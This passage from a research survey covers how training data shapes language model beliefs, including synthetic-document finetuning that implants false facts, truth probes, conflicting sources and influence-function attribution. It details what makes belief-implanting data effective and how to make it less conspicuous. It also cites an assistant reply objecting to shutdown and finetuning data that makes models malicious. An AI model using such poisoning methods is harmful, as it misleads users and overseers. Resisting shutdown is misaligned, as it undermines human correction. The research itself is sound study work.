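Genre seems to matter less. Training on invented conversations between a user and an assistant worked as well as training on documents, provided the model learned to predict both sides. Text that only explained the claim did worse than documents with the same total number of tokens, even though it reinforced the claim directly.

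### How many documents, and how many different ones

The team then trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 or 40,000 documents. Belief typically emerged between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or roughly 1 to 5 million tokens. Belief in plausible claims, measured by direct questions, was close to its maximum by 10,000 documents, while belief in egregious claims kept rising beyond that.

Every added document was new, so this test can't separate quantity from variety. In another test, the team separated them by fixing the number of training steps and reducing the number of unique documents, so the model trained on each document more often. They could cut the number of unique documents substantially without weakening belief in plausible claims, but not in egregious ones. With one egregious claim, the share of answers that followed it fell from 80% to 50% when the model trained on 2,000 documents about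 twenty times each instead of 40,000 documents once.

That drop was on direct questions, where the number of generation prompts had made little difference. The two results are compatible because even a single prompt yielded thousands of differently worded texts. Training on reworded texts may be enough to make a model repeat a claim, but copies may not work when the claim contradicts much of what the model has learned. This may be because the model soon memorises 2,000 documents and stops learning from them, while its older knowledge still determines the answer everywhere else.

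### Prior plausibility

The number of documents needed to implant a belief depends on the claim. Slocum and colleagues looked for a way to predict success before training. The original model's ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were a fairly weak predictor. A better predictor was the probability the original model assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions with one true and one false option. This probability explained about 60% of the variation in most of the later tests of belief.

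That figure is uncertain because it comes from only 24 claims, but the direction fits earlier evidence. Gottesman and colleagues found that a false statement in the prompt overrode rare facts more easily than common ones. In both cases, the influence of new text depends on how much old text contradicts it. Ten thousand documents could be more than enough to change a model's account of a golfer's career but too few to change its account of gravity reliably.

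Across open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, implanted beliefs were at least as firm in larger models as in smaller ones.

### Agreement between documents and credibility of sources

To find out what made a set of documents effective, the team started with poor ones. These contradicted the original description in places, supported the claim only vaguely, and contained obvious signs of machine writing, such as unfilled placeholders for names. Another model then revised them with different aims. Making the documents consistent with the description and making them support the claim more directly each strengthened the implanted belief a lot. Making them more realistic had much less effect.

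The apparent credibility of the sources had almost no effect. Results were nearly the same whether the team revised the documents to cite famous people and institutions, believable invented ones, or none at all. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the loss of authority may not be the cause. The original Llama model rated many of the documents as obviously synthetic, but training on them still implanted the claims.

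A careful human reader would weigh these documents differently. Let $H$ be the claim and $d_1, \dots, d_n$ the documents. If the documents are independent given the truth or falsity of $H$, Bayes' rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(H\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)}{P(\neg H\mid d_1,\dots,d_n)} = \log\frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{P(d_i\mid H)}{P(d_i\mid \neg H)}$$

Each document that is more likely if the claim is true adds to the sum. But if every later document only rewords the first, then given the first, the others are equally likely whether or not the claim is true, and each adds $\log 1 = 0$. A reader who knew that all 40,000 texts came from one description would count them as roughly one piece of evidence. The training loss does not correct for this, and the models' beliefs kept getting stronger as the number of derived documents grew.

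This is evidence that a model can adopt a claim without independent sources. Whether independent sources would help is unknown, because nobody compared these documents with 40,000 by separate authors. Separate authors would also disagree about details, and the revision experiment suggests that inconsistency weakens belief, so a model might adopt a claim more easily from one consistent source than from many that disagree.

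### What truth probes can and can't show

A model might learn to assert a claim while its activations still mark the claim as false. To check for this, researchers train a truth probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations $h$ for a statement and estimates the probability that the statement is true:

$$P(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}}$$

Training the probe finds a direction $w$ and an offset $b$ that separate true statements from false ones. The forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes earlier work in which shifting a model's activations along such a direction changed which statements it treated as true. The direction therefore helps produce the model's answers.

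Slocum and colleagues trained a probe on true and false answers to 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, though not the most egregious ones, the probe classified the implanted version as true and the original fact as false.

However, the probe gave similar results for models that had only read the claim in a prompt, and those models abandoned the claim under pressure. A positive result is therefore weak evidence of deep belief.

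In a stricter probe test, the team implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, added 20 subjects that they hadn't trained the model on, and searched for a single direction that separated true from false across all 60. They trained each probe on 59 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes picked out most of the implanted falsehoods but failed on all the claims about events after the training cutoff and on three of the five about events before it, so this method couldn't distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge.

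A successful probe doesn't prove that the model disbelieves a claim. The synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text, and the probe may have partly detected this difference. Including implanted *true* claims guards against a probe that merely detects synthetic training, but documents about true and false claims could still differ in style.

### Belief that depends on the prompt

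Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the flexibility of a prompt with the depth of finetuning. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false claims, putting the relevant claim in a tag before each document. They then filled the tag with a claim the model had never trained on and tested whether the model treated it as knowledge. They counted an answer as belief only if it followed the claim without mentioning that the prompt had supplied it.

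On simple questions, the belief rate for new claims rose from 9% in the original model to 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after 10,000, with 100 documents for each. Adding documents about the same claims helped much less. These are the results of training on 40 claims:

| Documents per claim | Follows a new claim | Follows it without citing the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 30% | 8% |
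| 1 | 44% | 21% |
| 10 | 46% | 21% |
| 100 | 56% | 28% |
| 500 | 57% | 32% |

The belief rate with 40 claims and 500 documents per claim (20,000 documents) was half the rate with 100 claims and 100 documents per claim (10,000 documents). The two experiments tested different sets of new claims, so the exact ratio means little. The result also concerns a general tendency to treat whatever is in the tag as true, rather than the influence of any one claim. It resembles Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that varied biographies of some people made facts about other people easier to extract.

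The resulting beliefs were shallower than those from ordinary document finetuning. For most types of claim, the model used a tagged claim in causal reasoning and rough estimates nearly as often as a model finetuned on 10,000 documents about that claim alone. But it abandoned the claim more readily when a user asked whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted the claim. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, followed about 90% of the new claims on simple questions, but it followed them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time.

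Sutradhar and Roger also measured how strongly words such as "false" and "wrong" showed up in the model's intermediate activations as it answered. A false claim in the tag produced a strong signal in the original model, but in the trained model the signal was about as weak as for true facts. As with the simpler truth probe, this measure suggested a deeper belief than the model showed in an argument.

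A further round of training rewarded the model for following a claim without citing the prompt. This raised the belief rate, but the rewarded behavior was very close to what the team were measuring, and they warn that the training may just have taught the model not to mention the prompt.

After ordinary document finetuning on a single false claim, models lost much of their ability to tell real people, places and things from fictional ones. The prompted version mostly avoided this problem. Training on thousands of texts that agree on one falsehood may therefore affect more than that one belief. However, *What happens when you train models on false facts* used truth probes on Llama 3 8B and found that unrelated control beliefs stayed largely stable compared with other categories.

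### When training texts disagree

All the documents for an implanted claim affirm it, whereas a debated concept has both supporters and critics. The loss function gives a first idea of what a model should learn from disagreement. Suppose that a share $q$ of the texts that complete a sentence about cake temperature give 450 °F and the rest give 350 °F. If the model gives 450 °F a probability of $p$, its average loss is

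$$L(p) = -q\log p - (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. If 70% of the texts give 450 °F, the model should assign it 70%. On this account, the more frequent claim wins. Slocum and colleagues cite Kang and Choi (2023) for evidence that models do resolve conflicts in their training data by claim frequency.

The calculation assumes that the context gives no clue about which answer is coming, but in real text it usually does. If one group of bakers writes only on its own forum, the model can learn to predict 450 °F there and 350 °F in cookbooks. Its answer to a plain question then depends on which setting the question resembles, and the overall count matters less.

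Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested whether models favour correct answers when right and wrong ones are equally frequent. He trained small models on 5,000 mathematics problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an error. In one version the errors were random, and in another a single false rule produced every error within each problem type.

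The natural test is to compare the probability of the correct answer with that of one wrong answer, but this is misleading. If there are $N$ equally likely errors, a model that simply matches the frequencies gives the correct answer 0.5 and each error $0.5/N$, so the correct answer wins without any preference for truth. Krestnikov therefore added up all the errors that his program could have produced:

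$$\text{share} = \frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

A model that only matches frequencies scores 50%. Against random errors, a model with 86 million weights scored 59.0%, although the one-to-one comparison would have given it 87.4%. Smaller models showed no preference for the correct answer. Against consistent errors, the 86-million-weight model scored 48.8%, and the shortfall from 50% came mostly from differences in length. One false rule of another design was an unexplained exception, with a score of 55.6% for the correct answer.

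It therefore matters whether a false claim's supporters are independent. People who make mistakes separately tend to make different ones, while people who copy a source repeat the same one. Different errors divide the probability of a wrong answer among them, so the correct answer can easily be the most likely single answer even when half the texts are wrong, whereas a shared error keeps all of that probability. So the effect that misleads researchers about a model's preferences still matters to someone who reads only its top answer. But these were small models trained on mathematics, and larger ones have much more background knowledge for judging a claim.

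### Trust in sources when claims conflict

Style can tip the balance between conflicting claims. Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, who are unconnected with the study of repeated text collections, invented 1,000 people and gave each two contradictory profiles. They wrote five biographies from one profile in one style and five from the other profile in another style, then finetuned Llama 2 7B on all of them. The table gives the share of test statements for which the model assigned a higher probability to the version from the first style:

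| Styles compared | Preference for the first |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |

Each profile had the same number of biographies and the same number of wordings, so neither count explains the model's preference for newspapers. The model still favoured newspapers when the test statements were in the style of a novel. In another family of models, the preference for newspapers over social media grew with model size.

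Li and colleagues suspected that models learn to favour the kinds of text that usually agree with other texts. To test this, they attributed biographies to invented newspapers. For some people, biographies from one group of newspapers agreed with most of the other text about them, and biographies from a rival group did not. For other people, the model had only one biography from each group. The model favoured the group whose biographies had agreed with the majority elsewhere. When both groups had equal support, it showed almost no preference.

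A text can therefore gain influence when its source agrees with other sources about other subjects. Independent sources may thus matter in a way that the experiments on implanted claims couldn't detect. Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) had likewise suggested that models learn during training to give more weight to sources that look reliable.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that credibility hardly mattered for implanted claims. This may be because Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, whereas Li and colleagues' model had to choose between sources in the same training set. Models may also respond to writing style and a record of agreement rather than to famous names. The preference was also modest, roughly 60 to 40 in Llama 2. A large difference in the number of texts could probably outweigh it, but this experiment kept the numbers equal.

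### Warnings that a claim is false

In the experiments on conflicting biographies, each text presents one version as true without mentioning the other. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) uses a similar design, with pairs of biographies that differ in one attribute. Debates differ from these pairs because critics repeat a claim in order to reject it.

Slocum and colleagues came closer to this when they added warnings to their synthetic documents. One version opened each document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both versions weakened belief in egregious claims but had little or no effect on more plausible ones. Labeling each text more conspicuously, as a fake document from "Makebelievistan", didn't help either.

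When the team asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models cited the disclaimer and identified the contents as false. Training on those documents still made the models assert the claims.

One kind of framing did prevent belief. The team trained a model on conversations whose system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. After they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. The same instruction was less effective in ordinary documents, though it did prevent belief in egregious claims. The team suggest that the model learned the claim as part of a role, so its ordinary answers didn't change. Models similarly know the contents of the Harry Potter novels without basing advice on them.

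These warnings don't closely resemble real criticism. After the opening lines, hundreds of tokens still assert the claim, and the model learns to predict them just as it would without the warning. A real critic would present evidence against the claim throughout the text, so the model would also have to learn the objections to predict the criticism. The results therefore suggest that a brief denial does little when the rest of the text affirms a claim, but they don't show that sustained criticism is equally ineffective.

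### Familiar or believed

Training can make a concept prominent in a model's responses without making the model accept it. Models trained with the basic form of synthetic document finetuning, which uses neither ordinary web pages nor the opening tag described below, raised the implanted subject where it was barely relevant. For example, a model trained on a false account of how the drug Relyvrio won approval brought it up when a user asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

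Slocum and colleagues call this salience and show that it differs from belief. When they told models that recent finetuning had taught them something false and asked what it was, the models sometimes named the implanted subject. The models named it about as often when the question described the new information as true, so their answers reflected the subject's salience rather than a judgment that it was false.

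The team also reduced salience while largely preserving belief by mixing in ordinary web pages and putting a fixed tag at the start of every synthetic document, without training the model to predict the tag. The model learned to bring up the subject mainly after the tag, but it still applied the claim when a question called for it. Cutting the number of synthetic documents from 40,000 to 8,000 also reduced salience, but weakened belief too.

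Mention counts might therefore be better at predicting how readily a model discusses a concept than whether the model endorses it. Criticism of a contested idea, such as a flat Earth, adds mentions, contexts and explanations. These could help a model define the idea, recognise it in new settings and describe its supporters' arguments, while the model continues to deny it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of debate. To do that, researchers would have to train several models on the same number of documents about one claim, with the same number of mentions. One model would get only documents that support the claim. Another would get half that support it and half that argue against it at length. A third would get the same arguments in documents that each present both sides. The researchers would then measure separately whether each model could explain the claim, raised it unprompted,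 and acted on it.

Existing results suggest different outcomes for the model trained on divided documents. If models match the frequencies in their training data, it should vary between the two answers. If the number of times a claim appears matters most and denials have little effect, as the experiment with warnings suggests for plausible claims, the model might believe the claim anyway. If the critics' documents are more formal, or agree more often with the rest of the training data, the model could adopt their version even if there are fewer of them.

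## Data attribution: which documents move an answer

Researchers who count mentions or edit training text start from the data and look at the effect on the model. Data attribution starts from something a model wrote and estimates which training texts made the model more likely to write it. The texts with the highest estimates should be nearly identical if influence comes mainly from repeating one wording, and should differ from one another if it comes mainly from varied discussion. However, the standard measure handles copies in a way that makes this inference unreliable, so this section explains the formula before the findings.

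### The influence-function formula

The most direct way to measure a text's influence is to train the model again without it. Doing this for each of hundreds of millions of training texts would take as many training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of retraining from a single finished model. The statistician Frank Hampel described them in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues scaled them up to language models with as many as 52 billion weights.

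Suppose that training has found the weights $\theta^\star$ that minimise the average loss over $N$ texts. Now give one text, $z_m$, a little extra weight $\epsilon$:

$$\theta^\star(\epsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(z_i,\theta) + \epsilon\, L(z_m,\theta)$$

Setting $\epsilon$ to $1/N$ has the same effect as adding a second copy of the text, and setting it to $-1/N$ removes the text. At the minimum, the gradient of the whole expression is zero. Differentiating that condition with respect to $\epsilon$ gives

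$$H\,\frac{d\theta^\star}{d\epsilon} + \nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star) = 0$$

Let $f$ be the log-probability of the model's answer to a question. Solving for the change in the weights and applying the chain rule gives the influence of the text on the answer:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(z_m) = -\,\nabla_\theta f(\theta^\star)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z_m,\theta^\star)$$

The factor on the right, the training-text gradient, is the rate at which the loss on the text rises as each weight increases. Training moves the weights the opposite way, which explains the minus sign. The factor on the left, the query gradient, is the rate at which the log-probability of the answer changes with each weight. The text has positive influence if a step that improves predictions of the text also makes the answer more likely.

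$H$ is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives. It measures how sharply the average loss on the training texts curves upward as the weights move away from the minimum. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks the movement in directions that would worsen predictions of other texts and allows more movement in directions that barely affect them.

For a model with 52 billion weights, the full Hessian would have about $2.7 \times 10^{21}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues therefore approximated it, treating the model's layers as independent and leaving out the attention layers. The derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of weights, which is false for large networks. The usual repair replaces $H$ with a better-behaved matrix, so the formula instead estimates how the weights would shift if training pushed on one text while keeping the model close to its present weights and outputs.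 Grosse and colleagues checked their scores against that quantity because retraining would have taken too much compute. They expect the method to miss large reorganisations inside a model, such as the formation of a new mechanism.

### A thousand copies of one text

We can check the formula exactly on a model with a single weight $\theta$. Suppose 10 training texts complete the sentence "Dante was born in" with "Rome", and $n$ copies of another text complete it with "Florence". The model gives "Florence" the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the loss is lowest when $p = n/(n+10)$.

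The query gradient is $1-p$, the training-text gradient for one of the copies is $-(1-p)$, and the Hessian is $p(1-p)$. The formula therefore gives

$$\mathcal{I}_f = \frac{(1-p)^2}{p(1-p)} = \frac{1-p}{p} = \frac{10}{n}$$

Dividing by the total number of texts, $n+10$, gives the predicted fall in the log-probability of Florence when one copy disappears.

| Copies | Probability of Florence | Predicted fall from removing one copy | Sum of the predictions over all copies | True probability after removing all |
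|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 0.0009 | 0.09 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 99.0% | 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0% |

With 1,000 copies, the formula accurately predicts the effect of removing one, since the other 999 keep the answer in place. Removing all 1,000 would reduce the probability of Florence from 99.0% to zero, but adding up the 1,000 predictions gives a fall to only 98.0%. The formula extends a straight line from a point where the curve is nearly flat, so it doesn't account for each removal making the remaining copies matter more.

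The influence of a group $S$ of texts is therefore a separate quantity:

$$\text{Inf}(S) = f\big(\theta^\star(D)\big) - f\big(\theta^\star(D \setminus S)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the whole training set and $D \setminus S$ is what remains without the group. Individual scores can add up to much less than the group's effect, as they do for copies, or to more. If one document links A to B, another links B to C, and an answer about A and C needs both, then removing either document ruins the answer, so each document's score equals the whole effect.

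The one-weight model's answer depends only on the count, not on how varied the wording is. Even so, a lone supporting text scores about 90,000 times as high as one of the thousand copies. A researcher who ranked texts by influence would see unique documents at the top and might wrongly conclude that variety matters more than repetition in this model.

Attribution studies mostly rank single texts, so they are better evidence of what kinds of text affect an answer than of how much repetition adds. Experiments that delete whole groups of documents and retrain avoid this problem.

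### From shared words to shared themes

Grosse and colleagues studied four models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion weights. They scored at least 10 million training sequences of 512 tokens each against outputs that included simple facts, solutions to arithmetic problems and replies by an AI assistant. These sequences were only part of the corpus.

In one reply, the assistant objected to a plan to shut it down and said it would prefer to "continue existing and learning". The 20 most influential sequences for the smallest model all shared short strings of words with the reply but were barely related to it in meaning. One was about Anglican bishops in colonial America, and another was about an Israeli government with "no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which the crew of a spaceship leave the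 computer Hal behind. The second was a story about a man close to death in a desert. Both shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme.

The same change appeared for other outputs. When the assistant solved a mathematical problem about a girl who sold clips to her friends, one influential text for the smallest model was a court document about the clips on a lift cable. For the largest model, the top texts worked through other mathematical problems. The team also translated two of the questions and answers into Korean and Turkish. In the smallest model, the English texts that had influenced the originals had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size.

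Simple facts were an exception. For the sentence "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index", influential texts often contained the needed information at every model size.

For large models, then, the contexts that support a concept include many that never name it, and a count of mentions misses these. This would also help explain why retellings in other genres helped larger models most in Lee and colleagues' study, since larger models seem better able to use text that shares the content but not the wording. However, the evidence is mostly a set of striking examples, and the models Grosse and colleagues analysed were smaller than the one that wrote the assistant's replies.

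They also found that, in the 22-billion-weight model, the top 1% of sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. But few sequences had much effect on their own. An influence score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the log-probability of the whole output by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight outputs in this analysis had a sequence that scored above 1. The outputs contained far more information than a score of 1 represents, so the team concluded that the model had learned each one from many texts.

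That conclusion doesn't favour either view of repetition, because a thousand copies and a thousand independent discussions would both give a long list of small scores.

A training sequence had noticeable influence only when the phrases related to the question came before the phrases related to the answer. In the reverse order, influence fell almost to zero. A document that mentions Florence and later Dante would therefore have little influence on the answer to "Where was Dante born?", even though a count of documents naming both would include it.

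### Texts that state a fact and texts that move the answer

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, searched a complete training set instead of a sample. They trained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion weights on two passes over the English part of C4, which has 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses the gradient of each passage, corrects it with an approximate Hessian and rescales it to a length of 1, so that long passages don't rank highly just because their gradients are large. The compressed gradients for C4 took up 87 terabytes.

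The team tested 5,415 facts, chosen to include rare and common ones, with prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". They distinguished between two properties of a training text. An entailing text states or implies the fact, as judged by another language model that made errors on 11% to 13% of a hand-checked sample. An influential text raises the probability of the answer. To measure this, they took the finished model, ran one more training step on a single text, and recorded how much the answer's probability changed. They compared TrackStar with BM25, a standard keyword search, and Gecko, a tool that finds passages with similar meanings:

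| Method | Facts with an entailing text in the top 10 | Average change in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding texts that state the fact, but the texts TrackStar found had two and a half times as much effect on the answer. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, even sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability by only 0.52%, compared with 0.90% for the sentences TrackStar retrieved.

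Some influential texts provided clues for a plausible guess. When the model correctly completed a prompt about where Alemayehu Shumye died with "Addis Ababa", the top text was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California with an Ethiopian name. For a Dutch writer's native language, the top text mentioned that he was born in Amsterdam. Other texts just made the answer more familiar. When the model wrongly identified the language of "Présent" as English, the third-ranked text was a web notice that repeated "Sorry, this entry is only available in English" over and over. Chang and colleagues suspect that repetition can give a barely relevant sentence a high score, because the method adds the gradients of all the tokens in a passage.

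The measure of influence may also be misleading. It trains the finished model for one more step, which follows the same gradients TrackStar uses to rank texts, so the test suits the method. It also measures what the model would learn from seeing a text again, and a model learns little from a statement it already predicts, even if statements like it taught the model the fact.

A breakdown by frequency supports this concern. Like Kandpal and colleagues, the team counted the passages in C4 that mention both entities in a fact. Among facts with 100 to 1,000 passages, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten texts entailed the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one entity's name. For rarer facts, partial matches made up more of the list, which fits the idea that the model was guessing from names and nationalities. But the share of entailing texts fell for facts with 10,000 or more passages.

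Lower influence scores for direct statements of the most common facts don't necessarily mean that models rely less on those statements. Chang and colleagues offer two other explanations. Some of the most common "facts" were errors in the dataset, such as a question about the country of a place called "City". The model may also have learned common facts early, leaving their gradients close to zero by the end of training. The table of copies shows the same effect on a smaller scale, with scores falling as support for the answer grows.

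Texts that entail a fact rose in TrackStar's influence rankings with each increase in model size and over the course of training, though other texts still influenced even the 8-billion-weight model more. Larger models may therefore depend more on documents that contain the fact and less on familiar names. Grosse and colleagues found that larger models draw on more abstract material, which seems to conflict with this result, but their finding concerns outputs such as an assistant's opinion about being shut down, which, unlike a birthplace, has no single source.

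### Facts and procedures

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) asked whether models use training documents differently when they recall a fact than when they work something out. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. They sampled 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) from the pretraining data and ranked them by their influence on each model's answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line between two points, and simple equations.

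They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for the answer itself:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B | 30% | 0% |

The larger model's lower factual figure doesn't show that it relied less on sources. Only 16 of the 40 factual questions were the same for both models, and the larger one was asked more obscure questions, such as the year in which Yale's Beinecke Library opened. A sample of 5 million documents may not contain the few pages that give an obscure fact.

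For reasoning questions, the answers' absence from the sample can't be the whole explanation. The team found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions elsewhere in the 5 million documents, but they had little influence on the models' output. Documents that influenced one slope calculation tended to influence the others, even though the numbers were different. Factual questions mostly showed no such overlap, and neither did most control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no calculation.

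Ruis and colleagues found 20 documents that explained how to calculate a slope, 7 in code and 13 in equations. They also listed the 100 documents that most influenced each model's answer to each of 20 slope questions. Eighteen of the slope documents appeared in the 7B model's lists, a total of 38 times. Only 8 appeared in the 35B model's lists, but they appeared 51 times, with at least one in every list.

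These results suggest that whether mention count or variety of context matters more may depend on the kind of concept. A person's birthplace helps with few predictions, so the texts that help with it are the ones about that person. A procedure helps wherever somebody applies it, and one good explanation can contribute to thousands of answers. Gwern's case for nonfiction over fiction rests on the same idea. A concept in sociology is probably a mix of the two, since it has a name and an author to recall and a pattern of explanation to apply.

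The study also contains weak evidence that repetition matters. In the 35B model, the top documents held a larger share of the influence for reasoning than for facts, although the team had expected influence on factual answers to be concentrated in a few documents. The team suggests that a model may need to see a fact many times to memorise it, and points out that factual answers often appeared in several of the top 500 documents. They also warn that the difference may be noise. For the reasoning question where influence was most concentrated, the top document was irrelevant.

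### Checking influential texts by retraining

Each of these studies assumes that texts with high scores are relevant to the behaviour in question. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the texts that contain a certain property, then kept only the test cases that the first model got right and the second got wrong. The removed texts must have made the difference in those cases, so a good attribution method should rank them at the top.

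The models used the GPT-2 design and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Four of the properties were points of grammar, such as the match between "boy" and "himself" in "The boy hurt himself". The others were facts, such as the capital of Poland. The team tested three approximations of the influence formula, and the table shows the best result for each property in the largest models. These results compare each text's influence on the right version of a sentence with its influence on a wrong one.

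| Property | Share of the top 10 texts that had it |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | up to 86% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative, and word order in questions | up to 51% |
| "himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, in a model trained on openly licensed text | 35% |
| Facts, in a model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

These shares are far above chance, because only a tiny fraction of the millions of candidate sentences named both entities in a given fact. But most of the top texts for a fact did not contain it. In the Wikipedia model, using the approximation that did best overall, 19% of the top ten texts named both entities and 66% named only one, for example Paris without France. Some just expressed the relation, such as "the capital of", with another country or none.

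For grammar, many texts that lacked the exact property still helped. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive pronoun but links "boy" to a masculine word. A model can therefore learn a pattern partly from contexts that a search for the pattern would miss.

The single-entity texts for facts are harder to interpret. They may show that a model learns to give common answers, as Christoph and colleagues suggested. But about 22% of the top texts were fragments without a finite verb, like "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the high ranking of these fragments to the step that rescales all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Some of the apparent influence of bare mentions is therefore probably an artefact of the method.

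For the Wikipedia model, the team looked at 3,221 facts whose entities occurred together at least ten times. The full model got 20.5% of them right, or about 660. Retraining without the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by a surprisingly small 3.2 points. The filtered model got 261 of those 660 facts wrong, but it also got some facts right that the full model had got wrong, because removing text about one capital made the model less likely to give that capital as the answer to questions about others.

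Nadkarni and colleagues had suppressed fact learning completely by replacing every recent document that named either entity. Sindlinger and colleagues kept sentences that mentioned only one entity if that entity had 30,000 or more mentions, because deleting every mention of a common entity such as France would have changed the whole corpus. The remaining mentions may explain why more facts survived. If so, frequent mentions of an answer help the model recall a fact even when they never connect the answer to the subject. The multiple-choice test would strengthen this effect, because the model only had to rank the right answer above an average of about 32 alternatives.

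The study used small models, a sample of the corpus and one training run for each amount of data. Its main lesson for the larger studies is that a list of influential texts mixes direct statements, useful indirect evidence and artefacts, and that the proportions depend on what the model has learned.

### Differences between training runs

Two models trained on the same data still come out different, because training starts from random weights and takes the texts in a random order. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should take this into account. If $\mu_D$ is the distribution of some measurement, such as an answer's log-probability, over many training runs on the dataset $D$, they define the influence of a text $z_k$ as

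$$\text{DistInf}(z_k) = \Delta\big(\mu_D,\ \mu_{D \setminus z_k}\big)$$

where $\Delta$ is any measure of the difference between two distributions. One choice is the difference between their averages, which is close to the older idea of influence. Another is the difference between their variances. In a small curve-fitting example, removing one data point moved the average prediction most, but removing its neighbour made predictions vary much more from run to run while hardly moving the average.

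Extra documents about a concept might also make recall more reliable across training runs without changing average recall. Studies of average accuracy would miss this effect. Mlodozeniec and colleagues didn't test for it. Their experiments used small networks on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits and predicting the strength of concrete.

They also explain why researchers have struggled to confirm influence scores by removing one text and retraining. Removing a single example changes the distribution so little that the randomness of training hides the effect. In the case of the thousand copies, removing one lowers the log-probability of Florence by about 0.00001. Suppose that the log-probability varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging over $R$ runs with the copy and $R$ without it gives a standard error of

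$$0.1 \times \sqrt{2/R}$$

which falls to 0.00001 only when $R$ reaches 200 million. Removing all thousand copies would produce an effect visible in the first run. Retraining experiments on large groups are therefore easier to carry out as well as more relevant to repetition.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove that influence functions approximate a more exact method, which follows the effect of one text through every step of training. The proof requires that training run long enough and meet certain technical conditions, but not that the loss have a single minimum. This answers part of the complaint that influence functions rest on false assumptions, but it doesn't make the scores of single texts add up to the influence of a group.

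### From one sentence to a concept

An influence function needs a particular output to explain, and this favours texts that resemble its wording. Someone interested in a concept would rather know which texts made a model use the concept at all, in whatever words. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, change the query to make this possible. They replace the log-probability of an answer with the strength of a concept in the model's internal activations:

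$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = \nabla_\theta f_v(x)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta) \qquad\text{where}\qquad f_v(x) = \langle v,\, a(x;\theta)\rangle$$

Here $a(x;\theta)$ is the model's activation for a test input $x$, and $v$ is a direction that represents the concept. A researcher can get $v$ from a probe trained on examples or from a sparse autoencoder. This formula omits the minus sign, which affects only whether a high or a low score counts as support.

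They tested the method on finetuning data that makes models behave badly well beyond its subject. Bad medical advice, for instance, can make a model express malicious views on unrelated topics. Each dataset was half harmless and half harmful. They ranked the examples, removed those with the highest scores, retrained the model and had another model rate how "evil" its answers were. For Qwen2.5-7B, Concept Influence identified the examples responsible better than ordinary influence functions did on all four datasets. Removing a set of examples and retraining also directly tests their influence as a group, which ranking single texts does not.

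Much faster methods did nearly as well in many settings. One of them measures how strongly each training text activates the concept's direction. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,161 seconds for ordinary influence functions. The speed matters because a study of a real concept would have to score a large part of a pretraining corpus.

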